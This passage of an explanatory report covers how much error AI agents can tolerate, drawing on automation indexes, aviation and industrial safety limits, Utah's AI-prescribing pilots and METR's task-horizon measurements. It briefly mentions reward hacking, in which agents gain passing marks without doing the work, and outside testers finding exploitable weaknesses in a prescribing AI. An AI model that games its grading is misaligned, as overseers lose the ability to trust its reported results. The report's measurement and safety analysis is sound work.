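| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task then takes the score of its lowest-scoring activity. If four of a task's activities score 1.0 and the fifth scores 0, the whole task scores 0, whereas an average would give 0.8. An occupation's index is the average of its task scores, weighted by how important each task is to the job.

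Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70 and mathematicians at 0.69. About half of all occupations score below 0.30. Cement masons, dishwashers and oral surgeons score exactly 0.

Much of this ranking follows from the instructions and the rule. Gao and Huang told the models to give a feasibility of 0 to complex physical work, highly nuanced emotional support, and final decisions on critical moral or legal matters. Any activity with a feasibility of 0 gets an index of 0, and so does the whole task that includes it. Manual jobs were therefore bound to finish near the bottom, however much or little harm their errors would do. Gao and Huang acknowledge this and say they don't present the resilience of manual trades as a new discovery. But a zero could mean either that AI can't do the work or that its mistakes would be intolerable. Dishwashers and oral surgeons get the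 same score, although a dirty plate does much less harm than a surgical error.

Gao and Huang also chose the intermediate values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which they call heuristic, and they suggest that later researchers adjust them using data from insurers. To test how much these values matter, they recalculated the index under two other rules. The permissive rule raised the top score at risk 4 from 0.3 to 0.7, and the strict rule set every score at risk 4 to 0. The order of occupations barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

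Gao and Huang take this as evidence that the ranking is robust, and it is robust to the size of the caps. But if large changes in how much risk firms accept hardly move any occupation, the caps can't have much effect on the ranking. All three rules still give infeasible activities a zero and score a task by its weakest activity. The permissive rule, as Gao and Huang describe it, also keeps the veto at risk 5. A ranking based on feasibility alone would show how much the risk scores add, but the paper doesn't include one.

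To check the models' scores, 11 technologists and 20 experts in fields such as law, ethics and management rated a sample of 100 activities. The experts and models agreed closely on feasibility, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but less closely on risk, at 0.57 for the technologists and 0.53 for the other experts. On the 34 activities on which the models disagreed most, the average risk score was 2.51 from the models, 2.69 from the technologists and 2.86 from the other experts.

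Gao and Huang kept the models' lower scores, arguing that the rule already penalises risky activities and that raising the scores would penalise them twice. This argument isn't convincing, because the score measures how bad a failure would be and the rule uses that score to set the penalty. If the managers are right that a mistake in some activity would lead to a lawsuit, raising its score from 3 to 4 corrects an error. For an activity that a language model can fully perform, that change would cut the index from 0.7 to 0.3.

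The veto is hard to reconcile with the break-even formula, in which a larger loss lowers the tolerance but never to zero. Under the veto, an agent that made one fatal error in a million attempts could not replace a person who made one in a thousand. A regulator might still forbid the agent, and an insurer might refuse to cover it, so the veto may predict how firms behave without showing that their caution is justified.

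### Accuracy at work and in private life

The same person may accept less error at work than in private life. Besanson and Todeschini surveyed 300 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in September 2024, and asked how important it was that their AI tools gave accurate results. Among the 170 who answered for both work and private life, 24.1 percent called accuracy extremely important at work, compared with 8.8 percent in private life. Including those who answered "very important" raises the figures to 67.0 and 32.9 percent.

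The difference between work and private life holds within individuals. Twenty-nine people called accuracy extremely important only at work, and three did so only in private life. This fits older research cited in the paper, which found that people check automated advice more carefully when they are accountable for accuracy. But people also use AI for different things at work and at home, so the survey can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the task.

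The survey didn't define accuracy and included no questions about error rates, so it can't show whether people would accept 5 percent errors at work or only 0.5 percent. The number of people left out of the analysis also doesn't match the appendix, which reports that 14.0 percent of respondents gave no answer about work and 14.3 percent gave none about private life. By those figures, at most 85 people lacked one or both answers, but the analysis leaves out 130.

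### Where the maps disagree

The table shows what each source measured for some occupations and tasks, and the error tolerance that measurement implies. None of the sources gives a tolerance as a percentage.

| Occupation or task | What the source measured | Implied error tolerance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | Seriousness of a mistake: 4.97 out of 5 | Very low | Singulariki |
| Pharmacists | Seriousness of a mistake: 4.83 | Very low | Singulariki |
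| Motorcycle mechanics | Seriousness of a mistake: 4.61 | Low | Singulariki |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Seriousness of a mistake: 1.76 | High | Singulariki |
| Substitute teachers | Seriousness of a mistake: 1.33 | High | Singulariki |
| Poets, lyricists and creative writers | Seriousness of a mistake: 1.57; automation index: 0.64 | High on both measures | Singulariki; Gao and Huang |
| Data scientists | Automation index: 0.71 | Fairly high | Gao and Huang |
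| Janitors and cleaners | Automation index: 0.01 | Unclear, because the index also reflects feasibility | Gao and Huang |
| Oral surgeons | Automation index: 0 | Unclear, for the same reason | Gao and Huang |
| X-raying carry-on bags | Worth automating: 2.80 of the 2.81 percent of working time it takes | Current screeners' error rate | Li and colleagues |
| Classifying animals | Worth automating: 5.13 of the 7.13 percent of working time it takes | Current zoologists' error rate | Li and colleagues |

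The maps match for creative writers, whose mistakes do little harm and whose work consists of text. They seem to conflict for cleaning. Housekeepers' mistakes are among the least serious in O*NET, while janitors, who do similar work, have one of the lowest automation indexes. The O*NET rating is the better guide to tolerance here, because a missed patch of floor does very little harm. A robot that learned to clean well would raise janitors' index without changing that harm.

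Li and colleagues disagree more seriously with Gao and Huang about security screening. Airport screeners have the highest automation rate in Li and colleagues' results, at 24 percent of their working time, assuming that firms in the same industry group share a system. Lifeguards and ski patrollers are also near the top, at 14 percent. These jobs rank high because they involve choosing among a few categories, whereas a zoologist may have to choose among more than 250. The calculation accounts for the danger of missing a weapon or a drowning swimmer only through the present error rate. Under Gao and Huang's scoring instructions, a failure that endangers life should receive a 5, which would rule out automation.

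Error tolerance should be very small when each error causes a large loss. This would allow an exceptionally accurate system to work alone, but not one that only matched tired staff.

Estimates for dentistry depend partly on how a study divides up the work. Li and colleagues estimate that computer vision could take over 16 percent of orthodontists' working time, while Gao and Huang score prosthodontists, who replace damaged teeth, at zero. Li and colleagues separate the visual part of a task from the rest, so an AI can read the scan even if a person has to treat the patient. Gao and Huang let one unsuitable activity disqualify the whole task. This suits deciding whether an agent can do an entire task unsupervised, but it leaves out most of the partial automation that could happen first.

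### Whether human error rates are the right standard

Li and colleagues argue that automation begins when a system matches human accuracy. In their view, less accurate systems can't replace workers, and more accurate ones cost so much more that they will usually become worthwhile later. This makes sense for a firm that buys accuracy a little at a time, but it is less persuasive for one that rents a finished model, because the model's accuracy on a given task may be well above or below that of the staff.

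The human error rate can also differ a lot from the tolerance. In the payment example, the clerks' error rate was nearly twice the tolerance, so an agent that only matched them would still need review. For support replies with inattentive reviewers, the tolerance was nearly twice the human error rate, so requiring an agent to match human accuracy would be stricter than necessary.

Evidence is mixed on whether people forgive machines less than they forgive one another, a common objection to the human standard. Besanson and Todeschini cite work by Logg and colleagues, who found that people often give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm, especially on objective tasks, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. In Besanson and Todeschini's own survey, people who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to demand more accuracy at work than at home. Familiarity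 may make people more forgiving, or forgiving people may be more willing to rely on AI.

Gao and Huang's experts gave higher risk scores than the language models did, which the paper interprets as an "institutional premium", the extra weight that accountable people give to possible disasters. But both groups rated only failures by AI, not the same failures by human workers, so the difference between their scores can't show that people judge AI more harshly than they judge human workers.

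Where people really are less forgiving of machines, the formula can include the cost. If an uncaught error costs L_A when an agent makes it and L_H when a person does, the agent is cheaper than the person when

1 − p < (h − a + eL_H) / L_A

Suppose a bad support reply costs $50 if a person wrote it and $100 if an agent did, because more customers leave after an agent's mistake. The replacement threshold then falls from 12.6 to 6.3 percent, and the review threshold also falls by about half. Resentment affects neither threshold unless it leads to a lost customer, a complaint or a lawsuit.

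The other objection is that AI makes different kinds of errors than people do. Gao and Huang emphasise that language models can fail unpredictably in rare cases, so an agent may handle hundreds of ordinary requests well and then do something no clerk would do. Comparing error rates alone can therefore be misleading. If clerks mishandle 3 percent of requests at an average cost of $50, their errors cost $1.50 per request. If an agent mishandles only 2 percent but its errors cost $100 on average, they cost $2.00 per request, a third more than the clerks' errors.

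Li and colleagues effectively assume that this problem doesn't arise. They use a curve fitted to their image-recognition models to convert each human error rate into a cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. This assumes that a person is confident and hesitant in the same proportions as an image classifier with the same error rate. The difference between human and machine errors could matter a great deal in airport screening. A smuggler can't know which bag will get through if human screeners miss weapons more or less at random, but if every copy of a system misses the same kind of weapon, a smuggler who discovers the weakness can use it at any airport with that system.

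Making different errors from the staff can also be an advantage when an agent checks their work. Three people approved Citibank's Revlon payment, and a reviewer who made different mistakes might have stopped it. An agent could therefore be worth using as a second check even if it is no more accurate than the staff and its errors are too damaging for it to work alone.

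## Written error limits and the testing needed to meet them

Few employers have written down how many errors a task can tolerate. Makers of aircraft and industrial safety equipment work to written limits, because one failure of their products can kill many people. These limits are a useful model for AI agents, but people often quote them without their units, and testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest ones.

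### One catastrophe per billion flight hours

In aviation, the limit depends on how bad a failure would be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, sorts "failure conditions", such as losing every flight display at once, into classes. Each class has a highest acceptable probability per flight hour, on average:

| Class | Typical effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
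|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold. In the cost formula, tolerance is roughly inversely proportional to the loss per error, so these steps would make sense if a failure in each class did about a hundred times as much harm as one in the class below.

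The numerical limits come from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

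The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each failure condition separately. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which a reader could easily mistake for a limit on the whole aircraft. Such a limit would be a hundred times stricter than the regulators intended.

Meeting the number isn't enough either. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

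### Failures per hour, per demand and per task

Factories and chemical plants use safety integrity levels, or SILs, from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard has one scale for equipment that operates only in an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off a reactor, and another for equipment that operates constantly or often.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
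|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

On the per-demand scale, the SIL 4 limit is 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give it as 1 in 100,000, which is the bottom of the SIL 4 band.

SIL 4's hourly and per-demand limits can allow about the same failure rate, even though the hourly figure is ten thousand times smaller. If a plant needs its shutdown valve once a year and the valve fails one time in 10,000, it fails when needed about once in 88 million hours. A plant that needed the same valve every day would see 365 times as many failures.

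Even rates per flight and per flight hour don't convert simply. The website MathPages compares two systems that each just meet a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours on an aircraft making ten-hour flights. The first system's chance of failing grows with the length of the flight, while the second's is the same on every flight, as it might be for a part that matters only at landing. If the aircraft makes two-hour flights instead, the first system still meets the limit. The second has five times as many chances to fail per hour flown, so its rate rises to five in a billion.

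An agent's error rate is usually given per task, so it must be converted to a rate per hour before it can be compared with an aviation standard. An agent that makes one error in a million tasks and does a hundred tasks an hour makes an error every 10,000 hours on average, which is a hundred thousand times as often as the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

"Failure" also means different things in different fields. The payment in the earlier example could tolerate errors in 0.056 percent of cases, which is within the SIL 3 band. But a SIL 3 failure means that a safety device didn't work when the plant was already in danger, while a payment error means a loss of about $10,000. The similar rates don't imply that a payment agent needs the engineering of a reactor shutdown system, or that it would be fit to run one.

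### The rule of three

An error limit is of little use unless someone can show that a system meets it. The simplest evidence is a run of tests with no failures.

Suppose an agent fails at rate f and its attempts are independent. Its chance of getting through n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester who sees such a clean record can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate left satisfies

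(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean attempts show only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent.

| Success rate to show | Clean attempts needed | Time at 1,000 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | About 7 hours |
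| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 99.9999% | 3 million | About 8 years |

An employer needs about 108 error-free replies to show that an agent meets the 2.8 percent tolerance for the support reply, and a bank needs about 5,400 error-free payments to show the same for the payment. One failure during the test raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank would then need about 8,500 payments in total.

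An agent that meets the error limit can still fail this test. If its true error rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing the test without an error. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent. An employer who wants an agent to pass quickly therefore needs one far better than the task requires.

The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one agent may not be. The shared fault in the earlier example spoils every support reply on one day in fifty. An employer who ran 3,000 test replies in a single day would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no errors. The rule of three would then put the error rate below 0.1 percent, when it was really 2 percent. Spreading the test over many days would be much more informative than adding replies on the same day.

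The agent must also stay the same during testing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions it covers, and evidence. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the affected parts retested because the old evidence may no longer apply. An agent that needs eight years of error-free attempts would therefore have to go that long without a relevant update, but few companies would keep a model unchanged for even eight months.

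Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that passed every case to a person would have a perfect record. A tester who uses this definition should also report how many cases the agent finished alone.

### Limits too strict to test

To show by testing that a catastrophic failure condition meets the aviation limit, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours in which it never occurred. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to log those hours.

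Manufacturers instead work out which combinations of smaller failures would cause the catastrophe, estimate how often each failure happens, and combine the rates. If an aircraft has two independent control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. The manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours without a failure to support the rate for one channel, and a fleet can supply that many.

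This reasoning holds only if the two channels fail independently. The FAA recommends a separate search for shared causes, such as a design or maintenance error that could disable both. For complex electronics and software, where failures often come from design mistakes, it also looks at how carefully the manufacturer specified, built and checked the system.

This method is harder to apply to AI agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail at once.

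Pairing an agent with a different kind of program could work better. Say a payment agent makes fewer than one error in a thousand payments, and a separate program that compares each payment with the signed contract misses fewer than one error in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than one payment in a million goes wrong unnoticed. The bank could support this by showing that the agent made about 3,000 payments without an error and the program caught all of about 3,000 planted errors, instead of testing three million payments without an error. The weakness of this method is that the planted errors have to resemble the ones the agent makes.

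### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars have the largest operating record of any AI system that can kill people and acts without a person approving each decision. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

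Cars sometimes kill people, so a realistic test has to estimate the death rate rather than require a record with no deaths. Estimating that rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in the RAND figures, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on injuries.

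By September 2025, the taxi company Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. It reported around 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have averaged about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a one in four chance of none. Waymo had therefore driven enough to provide a good deal of evidence about injuries but very little about deaths alone.

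Most of the dispute is about the human crash figures. Police never hear about many minor crashes, while driverless-car companies have to report even small ones, so researchers adjust the human figures upwards. The size of that adjustment partly determines how safe the driverless cars look. It matters less for serious injuries, which rarely go unreported.

A national death rate includes deaths on fast rural roads that a self-driving city taxi never uses, so it is fairer to compare the taxi with human drivers in the same cities. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted people and old cars with worn brakes. Beating that average is enough to reduce injuries if the taxi replaces an average driver, but it doesn't show that the taxi is better than a sober professional in a new car.

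The errors behind these objections would have to be very large to reverse Waymo's result on serious crashes. If the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, a reduction of 90 percent would shrink to 80 percent. A more difficult problem is that a company that updates its cars while they accumulate millions of miles is pooling the records of many versions. Pan and colleagues treat a software change as a repair, after which engineers need to monitor the system afresh. They also warn that field failures can cluster, which makes the true uncertainty wider than the uncertainty calculated from a simple count.

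### Releasing an AI prescriber in stages

Medicine has begun to use a different approach, in which an AI starts under full supervision and gets more freedom as its record grows. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system works from photographs of the face and answers to medical questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

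For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to about 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising to check 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a clinician. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

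If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 percent, or one patient in 33, with 95 percent confidence. With 500 patients, the bound falls to 0.6 percent, or one in 167. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers the next 500 patients. If so, the total is 600 and the bound is 0.5 percent.

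Testing would probably miss a rarer harm. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 90 percent chance of no such harm among the first 100 patients and a 61 percent chance of none among the first 500.

The first 100 patients also provide less evidence about the AI's safety than 100 patients treated without physician review would, because a physician approves every treatment they receive. If the AI proposes something harmful and the physician stops it, no adverse event follows. The requirement of no serious harm in that stage therefore tests the AI and the physicians together. Patients don't receive unchecked prescriptions until the second stage.

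The test of agreement does apply to the AI alone, but it's lenient. Nolla would pass if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, though the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 percent. With 25 disagreements in 500, it could be about 7 percent. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams, and agreement doesn't prove that the prescription was right. If reviewers notice only 80 percent of errors and find none in 500 cases, the error rate is below 0.75 percent, instead of the 0.6 percent it would be if they noticed every error.

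In the last stage, the sample is too small to find occasional mistakes quickly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. The same sample would soon reveal a fault that made a third of prescriptions wrong, which may be more useful to catch after an update.

This is probably enough for acne creams. Most mistakes would cause a rash or waste a few weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream, so reviewing a prescription after it has gone out can still limit the harm. The same 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill someone who takes it with the wrong medicine.

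Utah's older pilot deals with that difference by counting reviews separately for each group of medicines. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. A perfect record would put a group's error rate below 1.2 percent after the first step and below 0.24 percent after the second. This is stricter than Nolla's plan, and it prevents good results with an easier drug, such as asthma inhalers, from counting as evidence about antidepressants.

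Testing is also slow. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company reports no adverse events and says its AI agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time. But even 600 requests completed without harm would only rule out an overall rate of harm above about 0.5 percent, and they would show much less about any one group of drugs.

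Earlier results were weaker. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months, a rate that would have failed Nolla's test. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the harm from reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It also said that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The rule of three doesn't apply to deliberate exploitation, because patients trying to trick the system into a prescription aren't a random sample of ordinary patients.

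Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that the state's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted.

### Why a person may stay in the process

For some work, such as prescribing medication, the law currently requires a person whatever the error rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. An AI that made a tenth as many mistakes as doctors could therefore spare patients some harm, but they would still have to pay for a doctor.

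Utah had to suspend some of its own rules to run the pilots, but it can't suspend federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal permission, and whether federal law leaves prescribing to human physicians. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. A company that relies on such a signal takes a legal risk, because the agency could change its mind even if the AI's error rate stayed the same.

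A rule like this also makes it hard to collect the evidence for relaxing it. While a doctor approves every prescription, the state can learn how often doctors and the AI disagree, but not what happens to patients when the AI prescribes alone. A time-limited exemption for a low-risk treatment is a reasonable way to get that evidence, provided the state uses the results to decide what to do next.

Liability, by contrast, only makes errors more expensive. Utah's contract with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law the state hasn't waived. The company therefore bears more of the patient's loss, which discourages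 it from removing its reviewers too early.

Insurance can make that risk bearable. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK. The policy replaces a small chance of a ruinous claim with a regular premium, and an insurer that sees many claims may estimate the loss per error better than the company can.

A company may also keep a reviewer who prevents very few errors because doing so reduces its liability. Suppose an agent errs in 0.05 percent of cases, and a court would award $50,000 for an unreviewed error but only $20,000 if a professional had signed off. Even a reviewer who caught nothing would save the company an average of $15 per case in damages, so the company would keep paying for a review that cost $5. Customers would be no safer, and the reviewer might be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of finding.

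## Agent success rates by task length

To decide whether an agent can do a task alone, an employer needs to know how often the agent fails at it as well as how much error the task can tolerate. Agents generally fail more often on longer tasks. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, a research non-profit that tests agents mainly on software work. METR describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the agent takes.

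### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite METR used until May 2026, with about four human attempts at a typical task. METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

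An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff check suspicious successes for "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a passing mark without doing the work.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) sets out the mathematics in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. An equivalent way to write the curve is

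p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

T_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50 percent horizon is therefore h, and the 80 percent horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent would succeed at 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and a third of 80-hour tasks.

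A 40-hour horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for 40 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning a day's worth of support replies is a task of a few minutes.

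The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the code would probably finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that employee's work.

### Growth from an hour to a working week

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (March 2025) reported that the 50 percent horizon of the best agents, the task length at which they succeed half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best agent at the time, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks but reached 80 percent only on tasks of 15 minutes or less, as Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

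The horizon has since grown much faster. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

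| METR's result | AI model | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and similar | About a working week |

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. The horizon in the table rose from 59 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months, or one doubling every 3.7 months, which fits the faster rate.

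The individual figures are much less certain than that agreement suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The old suite had become too easy, with no task longer than 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

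There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. When Barry excluded tasks whose contents were public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributed the drop to noise in the results.

The November update removed the ceiling by adding tasks far longer than those in the old suite. But paying several engineers to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, and the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. The longest horizons therefore depend partly on how well METR can guess how long people would take.

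### Work that needs judgment

METR's update also included work that a program can't easily mark, and agents did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

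One likely reason is that developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The same delay makes it hard for an employer to measure how often an agent chooses badly. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks and said the weaker results didn't surprise him.

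Success rates on tasks that a program can grade may overstate agents' abilities. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains that developers can train on any such task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

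Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because agents misperceive the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But unless that conversion created almost all of the gap, benchmark horizons are not a safe guide to everyday research work.

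### What a 50 percent rate hides

An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks may have an even chance on each one, or it may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR found a mixture of the two when it tested GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

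Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar record on longer tasks. Cotra reports that of 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, it solved four reliably and ten only some of the time, and never solved the other five.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on the system and the task's length, they would expect all of a system's attempts at a task to have the same outcome about 60 percent of the time. This happened 83 percent of the time, so something about a task besides its length usually decides whether a particular agent can do it.

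How much an employer gains from retrying a task depends on whether the agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. An agent that always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third and has a 50 percent chance on the rest also has an overall success rate of 50 percent, but three attempts raise it only to 62.5 percent. In both cases, a person or an automated check has to identify which attempt succeeded.

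When an agent consistently succeeds at some kinds of task but not others, an employer with recurring work can run it several times on each kind, give it the kinds it always gets right, and keep people on the rest. For a one-off task that nobody has tried the agent on, the employer can't tell which group the task belongs to, so the average success rate is a better guide.

However, six successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent will always succeed, because an agent that fails 39 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing six independent attempts. METR's repeated runs can show which tasks are easy for an agent, but not whether its failure rate is within a tolerance of a few percent.

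Kwa warns against assigning an agent every task shorter than its 50 percent horizon. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, particularly when failures are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because although a better agent may need help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

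### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

Employers would learn more from the length of tasks an agent completes 99 percent of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure because its tests are too few and too imperfect to support it.

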